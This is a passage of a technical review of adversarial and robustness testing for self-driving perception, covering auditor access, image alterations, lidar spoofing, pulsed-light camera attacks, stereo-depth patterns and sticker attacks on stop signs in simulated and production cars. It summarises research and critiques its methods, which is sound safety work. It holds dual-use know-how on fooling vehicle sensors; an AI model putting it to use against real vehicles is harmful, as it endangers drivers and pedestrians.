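Sobh and colleagues then blurred the finished adversarial inputs. This reduced the loss in the segmentation score from 86.8% to 14.2%, but the loss in the detection score only from 39.8% to 31.4%. Blurring unaltered images lowered the detection score by 34.3%, so it would be a poor defence for a pedestrian detector. Here too, the search for adversarial inputs did not include the defence, although blurring is differentiable and would not have masked the gradient.

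### What each kind of test provides

The table combines these results with those on formal proofs and query counts in the previous sections.

| | White-box test | Black-box test |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case within a budget | Usually gets closer to it, and the weights also permit formal proofs; can miss errors if gradients are masked | Usually finds fewer errors for the same effort, but does not need usable gradients |
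| Cause of the failure | The tester can examine individual layers and separate the network from its preprocessing | The tester sees only which changes to the input alter the output |
| Realism | Assumes an attacker who has obtained the files | Matches what most outsiders know, and can include the complete system |
| Cost | Few runs of the network, but expert work to adapt the search | From about a thousand queries to millions, with little adaptation |
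| Repeatability | Exact, given the same weights, settings and random numbers | One method works on many systems, but camera noise and software updates can change the result |
| Exposure of trade secrets | The weights need protection | Lower, although the outputs can help to train a substitute model |

### How much access an auditor needs

A carmaker or supplier can run both white-box and black-box tests on its own network. People disagree about whether an outside auditor should be able to run both.

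*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need access to a model's weights, activations and gradients. The paper is mainly about language models, but much of its argument applies to perception. It notes that many black-box attacks are indirect, less efficient versions of white-box ones. An auditor who can only query a system also cannot test its parts separately. For example, if a filter in front of a sign classifier removes the adversarial pattern, the auditor may wrongly conclude that the classifier itself is robust. A developer who knows the test cases could also correct the outputs for those cases without fixing the underlying fault.

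They also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to the training data, code, documentation and internal test results. These records might show that a sign classifier was trained on very few pictures taken at night, which an auditor could otherwise discover only by choosing the right queries. They argue that a weak audit can be worse than none because it creates unjustified trust.

Brunner (2022), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Image Classifiers With Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, argues for testing without access. Real attackers rarely know the architecture and weights, so an error that only a white-box search can find may have little practical relevance. White-box attacks are also often tailored to a particular defence, which makes it hard to compare systems fairly. Brunner developed a more efficient version of the Boundary Attack that needs only labels, and applied it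 to neural networks, older computer vision techniques and commercial services. The attack made pedestrians disappear from the results of image recognition services run by Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Clarifai. A gradient search could not have tested those services directly, because their operators did not publish the weights.

However, a network may not stay secret. Brunner recounts how researchers at Tencent's Keen Security Lab broke into a Tesla's operating system and reverse-engineered its perception software until they found the lane detection component. In 2019 they reported that markers on the road could mislead it. Brunner considers it reasonable to assume that similar markers would have worked on other cars with the same software. One successful break-in can therefore make white-box results relevant to a whole fleet.

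*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more. According to the paper, queries work on any type of model, carry fewer risks than stronger access, and give results that are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. For a car, that guarantee holds only if the auditor queries the installed version, with its camera and preprocessing, and not just a copy of the network on a test bench.

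The arguments for realism support including black-box tests in an audit, but they do not justify withholding the weights. Black-box tests help estimate how easily an outsider could fool the network today. But a car may stay on the road for 15 years, and it is not safe to assume that its software will stay secret or that query methods will stay weak for that long. White-box tests are better suited to finding the errors that would matter if either assumption failed.

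The main practical objection to white-box access is that it could expose trade secrets. Casper and colleagues propose that auditors run their tests through an interface on the developer's servers, so that the weights never leave the company. Auditors could develop a test on a mock version of the network, then submit it to run on the real one. They might still be able to reconstruct the weights from the products of weights and activations, so someone would have to settle disputes over individual requests. Alternatively, auditors could work in a secure room at the developer's premises, under confidentiality terms like those in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet designed an interface that is comprehensive, flexible and secure.

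They also want every audit to disclose the auditors' access and methods. For a perception network, the disclosure should include the perturbation budget, the loss, the number of steps or queries, and whether the search accounted for preprocessing.

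## Weather, damage and sensor interference as test inputs

Besides searching for adversarial inputs, a tester can imitate rain, dirt and worn sensors by applying the same fixed alterations to every image, which requires only black-box access. Sensor interference falls between these two cases, because an attacker may cause it on purpose but often without knowing anything about the network.

### Fixed alterations

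Each fixed alteration has an adjustable strength, and testers usually try several strengths, as they do with perturbation budgets. Noise adds a random number to every pixel value, and blur averages each pixel with its neighbours over a wider or narrower area. Raising the brightness until light areas turn white imitates glare, dark patches imitate dirt on the lens, and a black rectangle imitates an object that blocks part of the view.

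These imitations omit some effects of real weather. In fog, contrast falls exponentially with distance, so fog that leaves an object at 10 metres with 74% of its contrast leaves one at 100 metres with 5%. A filter that lowers contrast equally across the image therefore removes too much from near objects or too little from distant ones. Rain, which a German audit also tested, puts drops on the lens, streaks in the air and reflections on the road, and a filter may reproduce only one of these.

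### Metamorphic testing

Labelling thousands of altered images by hand would take too long. Metamorphic testing avoids this by comparing the network's output on the altered image with its output on the original. For a steering network m, an alteration t and a tolerance τ, the test passes if

|m(t(x)) − m(x)| ≤ τ

If a network steers 3.0° to the left on a clear frame and 3.4° to the left on the same frame with added fog, it passes a test with a tolerance of 1°. Steering 5.2° on the foggy frame would fail. For a detector, the tester can require that it find the same objects in both frames, with boxes that largely overlap. The rule has to be different when the alteration should change the answer. For example, mirroring a picture of an empty road should reverse the steering angle.

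Like a robustness proof, the comparison misses any error that both outputs share, as it would if the bend required 10°. The tolerance is also hard to choose. A 1° heading error moves a car at 50 km/h about half a metre sideways in two seconds, but a much larger error in a single frame may do no harm if the next frame corrects it.

*Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco, 2025) describes MarMot, a tool that applies five such rules while the car is driving. It compares the outputs for the original and altered versions of each frame and turns the result into a confidence score.

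### 32 alterations on two networks

Lambertenghi and colleagues also ran a large comparison of image alterations. They found 38 types in the literature, discarded those that could make the picture useless for driving, such as turning it upside down, and used the remaining 32 at five strengths each.

The tests covered two networks, SegFormer and DAVE-2. SegFormer assigns a class to every pixel and was run on computer-generated street scenes. Its score is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the area that either covers, averaged over all classes. DAVE-2 controls steering and speed and was trained and tested in two driving simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car. In each simulator, it drove ten roads at five strengths of each alteration, for a total of 50 drives per alteration. A drive failed if the car left its lane or took longer than 200 seconds.

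| Alteration | SegFormer score, mean | SegFormer score, worst strength | Drives completed, Udacity | Drives completed, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | – | 100% | 100% |
| Scattered bright and dark pixels | 0.41 | 0.21 | 96% | 100% |
| Out-of-focus blur | 0.57 | 0.47 | 96% | 100% |
| Fog | 0.56 | 0.29 | 54% | 90% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 0.56 | 30% | 96% |
| Higher contrast | 0.66 | 0.65 | 90% | 52% |
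| Black patches | 0.65 | 0.64 | 58% | 66% |
| Black rectangles | 0.64 | 0.60 | 84% | 66% |
| Zigzag lines | 0.66 | 0.65 | 100% | 100% |

Among these alterations, scattered pixels did the most damage to the segmentation model SegFormer but hardly affected the steering model DAVE-2. Snow hardly affected SegFormer but caused DAVE-2 to fail in 35 of 50 drives in the Udacity simulator. Testers therefore cannot use results from one driving function to rank the dangers for another.

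The two simulators also give different results. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that this is because Udacity models wheel friction while Donkey Car moves the vehicle more directly. But the two versions of DAVE-2 were trained on different images, which may matter as much.

The zigzag lines caused no failures in 100 drives, although Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that all the alterations exposed failures. The lines did make the steering in the Udacity simulator less steady.

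The strength of each alteration has no physical unit. The researchers increased it until they could no longer understand the scene, and set the maximum just below that point. The fog scores therefore do not correspond to visibility in metres. They cannot be used to determine whether the network would fail within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a driving function is meant to work.

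### Retraining on altered images

Lambertenghi and colleagues then trained both networks further on altered images and tested them in simulated weather. SegFormer's score rose from 0.37 to 0.52 in fog and from 0.39 to 0.65 in rain. The gain in rain is more impressive because the alterations included a fog filter but no rain filter. DAVE-2, tested only in Udacity this time, completed 57% of its drives in fog, up from 14%, and 78% in snow, up from 35%.

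Some of this improvement may come from more training. The additional images showed new roads and scenes, and both networks improved even in clear weather, with DAVE-2 rising from 64% to 78%. Lambertenghi and colleagues compared the retrained networks only with the originals. Comparing them with copies trained on unaltered images of the same new roads would have separated the effect of the alterations from that of the extra training. The retrained DAVE-2 also steered less smoothly in most conditions.

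In the paper's most striking gain, from 5% to 85% success under a dark, overcast sky, the 5% is probably a misprint for 50%. The same table lists seven failures before retraining, which would be a 50% success rate on 14 roads. The paper mentions 15 test roads, but its other percentages fit 14.

Software generated all the weather in these tests. Lambertenghi and colleagues did not compare it with real camera recordings, and they warn that the gains may not carry over to real roads.

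### Searching for meaningful changes

A fixed list of alterations contains only those that somebody thought of. *SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) instead searches through features that a person would recognise, such as the colour of the car ahead. The tester starts with a requirement, for example that the car must not accelerate when another vehicle is less than 10 metres ahead in the same lane. A diffusion model then changes one feature that should be irrelevant. If the network violates the requirement, a vision-language model looks for what the failed images have in common, and the next round explores that feature in more detail.

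In a black-box search on images from real driving datasets, changing the color of the vehicle ahead to blue, green or teal consistently led to failures. Teal was not on the tester's original list of colors. Trucks appeared in more failures than any other vehicle type.

This kind of test depends on the diffusion model changing only the intended feature. If replacing a car with a truck also makes the vehicle appear farther away, accelerating may no longer violate the requirement. The edited image may also contain artefacts that no camera would produce. Testing the network on photographs of real teal cars would show whether the colour causes the failure.

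Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026), in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, use an explanation method called Integrated Gradients to choose where to alter the image. The method gradually fades in the image from black and adds up how strongly each pixel affects the steering along the way. This produces a map of influential pixels for each image, and the researchers combine the maps from a set of representative images. Their search then adds, moves, resizes or removes small circles of noise, mostly in the influential areas, and keeps the patterns that change the steering most while altering the fewest pixels.

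Computing the map requires white-box access, but the search itself uses only the network's outputs. In tests with a small wheeled robot, the median success rate was 70%, compared with 53.9% for a search without the map. Part of the gain came from optimising each pattern over several images instead of one.

Unlike the studies above, this one checked its simulation against a real robot. Of the patterns that made the simulated robot fail, 95% also made the real one fail, but the simulation predicted only 67% of the patterns that made the real robot fail. Such a simulation is useful for finding failures, but a pattern that the simulated robot handles may still make the real one fail. The figures for a car could be quite different.

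### False and missing lidar points

If a pulse from another laser arrives after a lidar emits its own pulse but before the reflection returns, the lidar may record a point where there is no object, at a distance determined by the arrival time. The interfering light can remove a real point only by masking its reflection or replacing it with a false one. The perturbation budget in such a test is the number of false points the laser can reliably produce and the area in which it can place them.

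Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, tried to make Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, detect a false obstacle about five metres ahead. They could reliably add about 60 false points to the LiDAR data within a horizontal angle of 8°. Simply replaying false points failed, as did placing them at 100 different angles or in 100 random shapes.

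They then used white-box access to optimise the position and shape of the points. The loss had to account for the software that groups the network's outputs into objects and discards weak candidates. Gradient search alone succeeded in 30% of cases because it often got stuck at local optima. Sampling many starting positions first, much like PGD with restarts, raised this to about 75%. In Apollo's simulator, the false obstacles made one moving car brake hard and kept another from leaving a junction.

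Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, fooled detectors without access to their weights or any queries. A car a few metres away should produce about 2,000 points, but 60 were enough for the detectors to report one. They argued that detectors learn to accept such sparse patterns because a car partly hidden behind another also produces few points. But the detectors also accept these patterns at close range with nothing in front, where a real car could not produce so few points.

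Sun and colleagues took the point patterns of partly hidden cars and placed them five to eight metres ahead. With 60 points, this fooled three detectors of different designs in about 80% of cases. They also used a white-box method to make 20 patterns that fooled a later version of Apollo, but none of these worked on the other two detectors. With only 20 attempts, the true transfer rate could be as high as 14%, which is still far below 80%. Understanding how the sensor works was more useful here than having the gradients of one network.

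The same explanation led to a defence. A laser beam cannot pass through a solid car, so many points behind a supposed car, or empty space inside it, show that the detection is wrong. A check based on this reduced the attack's success rate to 5.5%, and a redesigned detector reduced it to 2.3%.

Cao and colleagues recorded their false points with a real lidar indoors, while Sun and colleagues generated theirs by computer within limits they had measured on the same model of lidar. Both teams then digitally merged the points with recordings of real roads, so their success rates do not reflect the difficulty of aiming at a moving car.

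### Newer lidars and moving vehicles

Both studies used an early type of lidar that fires at predictable times. Some newer lidars vary their timing at random or give their pulses a recognisable pattern, which makes false points harder to place. According to *Navigating Threats* (2024), researchers could still remove objects from these lidars' point clouds with rapid laser pulses, because this method does not have to match the lidar's timing.

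The survey also describes PLA-LiDAR, a method that can inject thousands of points and has been tested with both the attacker's vehicle and the target vehicle moving. That many points might let an attacker imitate a complete car. The check for impossible gaps might then fail.

Some vehicles also use lidar to work out their own position, by matching each scan to a map or to earlier scans. An attacker can shift this match by using a laser to add false points. Earlier attacks often failed in streets and buildings with many distinctive features. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) report much higher success rates in these places when the false points move in a coordinated way. As a defence, they compare the lidar's position estimate with the motion measured by inertial sensors, which external lasers do not affect.

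According to *SoK* (2025), a review that traces sensor attacks through the driving software, removing an object from the lidar data can lead to a collision only if the software relies mainly on lidar when it combines sensor data. The removal must also continue with little interruption while the vehicle is close to the object.

### Pulsed light and HDR cameras

Many cameras take several exposures of different lengths and merge them into one image, a technique called high dynamic range (HDR). The short exposures preserve bright areas and the long ones preserve dark areas. In one commercial sensor, the shortest exposure lasts about 0.8 milliseconds and the longest lasts 50 milliseconds. A brief flash is much more likely to fall within the longest exposure. The exposures then no longer show the same scene, and the merged image can be too dark or too bright.

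In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) used a pulsed light to cause this deliberately. They compared it with steady light and with randomly timed flashes to separate the effect of the timing from dazzle alone. The table shows the share of frames that were at least 80% darker than under each comparison light.

| Camera | Compared with steady light | Compared with random flashes |
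|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 50.0% | 24.9% |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | 33.7% | 33.5% |
| Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3 | 0% | 8.0% |
| Three other cameras | 0% | 0% |
| Raspberry Pi HQ Camera, without HDR | 1.0% | 6.3% |

The Wyze security camera provides the clearest evidence that the timing of the light matters. Steady light and random flashes brightened its image, while pulsed light made it darker than it was with no added light. The camera without HDR was also affected. Between 27% and 30% of its frames were at least 50% darker than under the comparison lights, so HDR cannot be the only cause of such failures.

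Domeke and colleagues simulated the attack before testing it on real cameras, and the results agreed only in part. In both the simulation and the camera tests, the effect weakened at greater distances, at wider angles and in brighter surroundings. In the simulation, a stronger light made the night image steadily darker, but on the iPhone the median frame became brighter, and the change was largest at half power.

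They also tested a comma 3X, a device that runs OpenPilot, in a parked car with the light three metres in front of it. In 23% of frames, the area around a traffic cone was at least 50% darker, and in the worst frame its contrast with the background fell by 91%. A speed-limit sign and a pedestrian became brighter, with glare around them. OpenPilot's display showed neither the planned path nor the warning of a blocked path that had appeared without the pulses. Domeke and colleagues did not observe the software's internal state and do not claim that detection, planning or control failed.

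In the simulation, the effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres and stayed below about 8% by day. A car at 50 km/h covers 10 metres in 0.7 seconds, so a roadside light would have little time to affect a passing car. A light on a vehicle ahead, or one aimed at a waiting car, would have more time.

A possible defence is to discard an exposure that does not match the others before merging the rest. In 756 simulated cases, this reduced the median brightness error from 60% to 13%. The simulation corrupted only the longest of three exposures, and the researchers could not install the defence in a commercial camera.

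### Stripes and stereo depth

A pair of cameras can estimate distance by finding the same point in both images. The distance is

Z = f · B / d

where f is the focal length in pixels, B the distance between the cameras, and d the shift of the point from one image to the other. With f = 1,000 and B = 0.3 metres, an object 10 metres away shifts by 30 pixels. If it carries stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, shifts of 20 and 40 pixels match almost as well. They correspond to distances of 15 and 7.5 metres.

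The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that researchers there and at two Japanese universities found this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and neural networks. They projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and part of it appeared close enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. Their tests included a real vehicle and sensors on a closed site. Ordinary fences can have the same effect, so the weakness matters even without an attacker. The announcement gives no distances or success rates, so it is difficult to judge how often this would happen.

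A repeated pattern is not always enough to distort a distance estimate. In *DepthVanish* (2025), a small patch with a simple repeated pattern produced an estimate of 7.1 metres for a true distance of 7, so the researchers had to optimise the pattern's structure. The Florida team reports that a small pattern can work if it is well placed. The two results are compatible if the pattern's design and position matter more than its size.

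Other physical tests of stereo depth also had gaps. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) used real cameras mounted on a ground vehicle at the height of a typical SUV, and collected about 144 image pairs per test. Without lidar to measure the true distance, the researchers calculated the errors against another estimate made from the images. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) covered an entire car with an optimised texture, which caused missed detections and planning failures in Apollo. Its physical check used a 1:30 model, which would be about 15 centimetres long for an ordinary saloon. This confirms that the texture can still work when printed and captured by a real camera, but not that it works at normal driving distances.

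### Blur and interference in a simulated drive

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) applied three camera attacks to two end-to-end driving models, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA simulator. The first blurred the image, as sound waves can do by disturbing a camera's image stabiliser. The second added coloured strips like those from electromagnetic interference in the camera's circuits. The third added ghost objects by changing pixels by at most 4 or 8 steps. All three were black-box attacks that made no queries, and all other sensors worked normally.

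The driving score fell by up to 99%. Altering only some of the frames caused severe failures, even though the models also received undisturbed lidar data. A second sensor therefore does not necessarily protect an end-to-end model.

Sahu and colleagues ran all the driving tests on one simulated route of 1,130 metres. They produced the blur and the strips in software and left tests on a real vehicle for later work. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each offence, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that completes 80% of the route and commits both offences scores 80 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 33.6. A car that stops safely after 11 metres and never moves again scores about 1, so a 99% drop in the score does not by itself mean that the car crashed.

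## Tests of whole driving systems and production cars

Most of the tests so far ended at the output of one network. To find out whether a car would also drive wrongly, a tester has to include the software that uses this output, as well as the car's speed and brakes. In *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024) define a system-level attack as one that changes the car's surroundings so that the car violates a functional or safety requirement. Their database search returned 9,748 papers. They filtered these by publication venue, followed up references and had three reviewers assess the candidates, which left 21 papers. Such strict selection probably leaves out some relevant work, but few studies seem to follow an attack through to the car's behaviour.

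### Between a wrong detection and wrong driving

A detector processes each frame separately, so its output can flicker. A tracker smooths this out by linking detections of the same object from frame to frame. It typically starts a track after H detections in a row and deletes it after R misses in a row. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) lists three pairs of settings: H = 4 and R = 6 in Baidu's Apollo, H = 3 and R = 5 in the open-source system Autoware.AI, and H = 4 and R = 40 in a research tracker.

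Suppose a car is already tracking a sign, and stickers then hide it in 90% of frames, independently of one another. The chance that the next six frames all miss the sign is 0.9⁶, or 53%, but for 40 frames it is only 1.5%. So the same stickers could soon make Apollo drop the sign but would be much less likely to succeed against the research tracker. An invented object has to appear in several consecutive frames before it reaches the planner.

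Some cars store a sign's type and position until they pass it, so one correct detection can be enough. Other sensors and maps may also correct an error, depending on which source the software prioritizes when they disagree.

Some errors affect the planned path far more than others. Missing a parked car on the far side of the road may change nothing, while missing an oncoming car for a second during a left turn can cause a crash. Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, showed that standard measures of detection quality can overlook this difference. They tested two planners in five scenarios in the CARLA simulator:

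1. They removed one vehicle at a time from the planner's input and kept the cases that led to a collision.
2. They shortened each gap in detection until the planner only just failed.
3. They used a random search, modelled on the Boundary Attack, to restore as many correct detections as possible without preventing the collision.

The remaining errors still caused collisions but scored very highly on the usual detection measures. Sadeghi and colleagues therefore also used a measure that penalises one long gap more than scattered misses, which a tracker usually bridges. They fed the errors directly into the planner, so the study does not show whether any manipulated image could produce them.

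Whether a missed stop sign makes a car run past the stop line depends on the car's braking distance. A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant deceleration a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 35 mph (56 km/h), this is about 20 metres with hard braking at 6 m/s² and 36 metres with gentler braking at 3.4 m/s². An attacker therefore has to keep the sign out of the tracker's list until the car is closer to the line than its braking distance.

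### Stop signs in a simulated car

In 2023, Wang and colleagues tested whether stickers that hide stop signs from a detector would also make a car drive past the stop line. They used four detectors and three white-box attacks: RP2 (the sticker method described earlier) and two later methods, SIB and FTE.

They printed full-size signs, filmed them from the driving lane in nine distance ranges, from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often the detector found them in each range. In a driving simulator, they deleted correct sign detections at random to match these rates. The remaining detections went to a tracker, a planner from Apollo and a speed controller from OpenPilot. The simulated car drove ten times at each of three speeds: 25, 30 and 35 mph (40, 48 and 56 km/h).

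The table shows the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign, averaged over the nine ranges, and the share of drives in which the car crossed the stop line. The last two columns give the results after Wang and colleagues redesigned three of the attacks.

| Attack and detector | Sign missed, original | Line crossed, original | Sign missed, redesigned | Line crossed, redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
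| RP2, YOLOv2 | 71.2% | 0% | 87.8% | 100% at 25 mph |
| SIB, YOLOv3 | 53.1% | 0% | Not run | Not run |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 53.3% | 0% | 70.4% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 41.0% | 0% | 62.3% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |
| SIB, Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0% | Not run | Not run |

None of the original attacks made the car cross the line, because they worked poorly at the distances where the car had to detect the sign. At 30 mph, the car needs about 15 metres to brake. Between 15 and 20 metres, YOLOv3 still detected the sign with SIB's stickers in 90.4% of frames, so the tracker registered it in time for the car to stop.

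The averages also made the attacks look stronger than they were. YOLOv2 never detected even an unaltered stop sign from more than 20 metres away. Five of the nine ranges lie beyond that distance, and each contributed a value of about 100% to RP2's average. In the four closer ranges, the detector missed the altered sign in only 35% of frames on average. Between 10 and 20 metres, it detected the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

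The redesign changed how the search chooses the size of the sign in the image. The size in pixels is s = L · f / D, where L is the real size of the sign, f the focal length and D the distance. Earlier attacks used all sizes within a range equally often. However, a car approaching at constant speed records far more frames in which the sign is small, because driving from 40 to 20 metres away takes twice as long as driving from 20 to 10. The number of frames at each size is proportional to 1/s², and the redesigned search samples sizes accordingly. It also excludes sizes that occur only within the braking distance or at which the sign would be hardly detectable anyway.

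With both changes, the share of drives that crossed the line rose from 0% to about 70% on average, although the share of missed frames rose by only 17 to 21 percentage points. The average excludes speeds at which the car failed to stop reliably even for an unaltered sign, so it omits YOLOv2 above 25 mph. Besides both changes, FTE on YOLOv5 needed a smoother pattern to cause any violations at 25 mph.

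In later tests by Wang and colleagues, some existing attacks had system-level effects, which contradicts their general conclusion that existing attacks cannot achieve any. When they reduced the maximum braking from 6 to 3.4 m/s², the original FTE attack made the car cross the line in 20% to 50% of drives at 35 mph, depending on the tracker. They also tested a printed T-shirt that an earlier study had designed to hide its wearer from detectors. The original T-shirt led to a collision with the pedestrian in 47% of drives, and the redesigned version led to one in 82%.

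The simulation probably overstated the car's robustness, because it deleted each detection independently. In real video, neighbouring frames look alike, so misses are likely to come in runs, and a tracker drops an object only after a run of misses. All four detectors date from 2020 or earlier, and the tests did not include a real car.

### Four production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested the same three attacks on four production cars. Earlier studies had each tested at most one car model. The four came from a list of five: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. The researchers agreed with the manufacturers not to disclose which four they tested or which results belong to which car.

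The researchers had no access to the cars' networks, so they made the patterns using two substitute models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and relied on the patterns transferring to the cars. Nobody had published the code for the three attacks, so the researchers rebuilt them from the papers and from correspondence with the original teams. On research models, the rebuilt RP2 and FTE performed about as well as the originals, and the rebuilt SIB performed better.

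Car 1 recognised only stop signs, cars 3 and 4 only speed limits, and car 2 both. The researchers tested each of these five functions with three attacks and two substitutes, for a total of 30 combinations. They drove each car past each sign three times on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which for a stop sign is before the car passes it. The three cars that read speed limits display a new limit only on passing the sign, because the limit applies from there on.

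In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack had no effect in any of the three drives. The other two, RP2 with Faster R-CNN as the substitute and SIB with YOLOv5, hid the stop sign from car 2 in all three drives. Neither attack hid the speed limit sign from the same car. FTE failed on all four cars, although its original paper had reported success on a production car of an unnamed model.

The overall success rate was 2/30, or 6.67%. The original papers had reported transfer rates of 18.9% for RP2, 46.1% for SIB and 89.8% for FTE, an average of 51.6%. Part of the difference arises because the original papers measured success on individual frames, whereas an attack on a production car succeeded only if the sign stayed hidden for a whole drive.

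With only three drives per combination, the individual results are less certain than they look. An attack that fails in all three drives could still have a true success rate as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. Wang and colleagues think more drives would be unlikely to change the results, because the results never varied within a combination and each drive gave the car many chances to detect the sign. Testing one car already took over two hours. Doing 30 drives per sign would have taken at least ten hours, and the light would have changed too much in that time for a fair comparison.

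The low speed probably helped the cars detect the sign, because the longer a sign is in view, the harder it is to keep it hidden from them. The cars drove at 5 mph (8 km/h), the maximum allowed on the roof, and started about 50 metres from the sign. They took about 22 seconds to reach it, compared with about three seconds at 35 mph.

The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. They got this figure by adding up all sales of the five brands, including one they did not test. This method treats every model of a brand as having the same system, which seems unlikely, so "at least" is not justified.

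### How sign memory changes the odds

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars stored signs they had seen. To check, they parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, covered the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where it had been. Cars 2, 3 and 4 behaved in every run as if the sign were still there, and car 2 did so for both types of sign. Car 1 had lost the sign after 20 seconds, the shortest wait tested. Ordinary trackers typically keep an object for no more than three seconds, so the other three cars must be storing the sign's position as well as its type.

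This memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to invent one. Suppose that a car has ten independent moments at which it can detect a sign, and that one detection is enough to store it. An attacker who wants to hide a sign has to succeed at all ten. With 90% success at each moment, the attack works overall in

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

of drives. An attacker who wants to invent a sign needs to succeed only once. With just 10% success at each moment, this attack works in

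1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

of drives. Judged by individual frames, the hiding attack would look nine times as effective as the one that invents a sign, yet it succeeds in far fewer drives.

Wang and colleagues turned this into two measures, which they call SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing ones:

SysHA = ∏ fᵢ^(d/nvt)

SysAA = 1 − ∏ (1 − fᵢ)^(d/nvt)

Here d is the distance over which the sign is detectable, divided into n equal ranges, and fᵢ is the share of frames in range i in which the attack succeeds. The car travels at speed v and needs time t to store a sign. It covers the distance in d/v seconds, which contain d/(vt) moments of length t, or d/(nvt) in each range.

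At equal success rates per moment, making the system detect a nonexistent sign is never harder than hiding a real one, because hiding must succeed at every moment and a false detection only once. With five independent moments and a 50% success rate at each, hiding works in about 3% of drives and false detection in about 97%.

The researchers then used new outdoor measurements on research models to recalculate the success of the three hiding attacks. The transfer columns are averages over six target models.

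| Attack | White-box, average per frame | White-box, SysHA | Transfer, average per frame | Transfer, SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Even with white-box access, the success rates of RP2 and FTE fell to 6.6% or less. RP2 hid the sign in nearly every frame from more than 20 metres away, but in only 10% of frames between five and ten metres, where the detector would have found and stored it. SIB did much better because its success rate was 56.6% even at its weakest range.

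Surprisingly, RP2 and FTE did better in the transfer tests than with white-box access. The white-box tests used one detector per attack, whereas the transfer figures are averages over six. A few especially vulnerable detectors could have raised those averages, but the averages alone are not enough to confirm this.

SysHA also depends heavily on t, the time a car needs to store a sign, which nobody outside the manufacturers knows. The parking test showed only that one second is enough. For RP2 at 30 mph, the formula gives 15% if t is one second, 2% if it is half a second and practically zero if it is a tenth of a second. The published 6.6% is an average over three speeds and 20 values of t from 0.05 to 1 second. It can be used to rank attacks, but not to predict how often one would succeed on a particular car.

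The formulas also assume that success at one moment is independent of success at the next. But the same stickers in the same light will tend to work, or fail, at several moments in a row. In the extreme case, where they work either at all ten moments or at none, a 90% success rate at each moment means 90% overall instead of 35%. SysHA is therefore likely to be too low and SysAA too high.

Memory cannot fully explain why so many attacks failed on the four cars. All six patterns failed on Car 1, even though it did not store the sign. Car 2 stored stop signs, but two patterns still hid them in every drive. Wang and colleagues call memory only one potential major factor. The cars' networks may also have responded differently from the substitute models.

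The new measures change which attacks look dangerous. SIB has one version that hides a stop sign and another that causes a false detection of one. With white-box access, the hiding version is about three times as successful per frame, but by the new measures it succeeds in 45.1% of drives and the false-detection version in 87.6%. In the transfer tests, the figures are 12.4% and 64.2%. Placing a pattern for short distances inside a larger one for long distances raised the average success per frame of false detection by 22 percentage points. It raised SysAA only from 98.2% to 100%, so the simpler pattern would have done almost as well on that measure.

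However, the researchers tested only hiding attacks on the four cars. They did not test whether invented signs are as effective on them as the formula suggests. The outcome of an attack that turns one sign into another would depend on whether a later reading overwrites the stored one, which they also did not test.

### A test track in 2019

An older test on a production car had a much higher success rate. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at the car supplier Harman altered speed limit signs so that a car would read a different limit. They designed the changes using their own small classifiers, trained on German signs, and used only shades of grey so that the changes would look like wear or sun damage.

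The researchers expected fewer than 5% of the signs to transfer to the car, and printing hundreds of full-size signs would have been expensive. They therefore tested about 1,500 designs by showing them on a television and photographing it from different angles at distances of 7 to 15 metres. A network that had not been used to make the signs then classified the photographs. About 100 designs fooled this network in more than 90% of the views in which it read the original sign correctly. The researchers chose the final set from these by hand.

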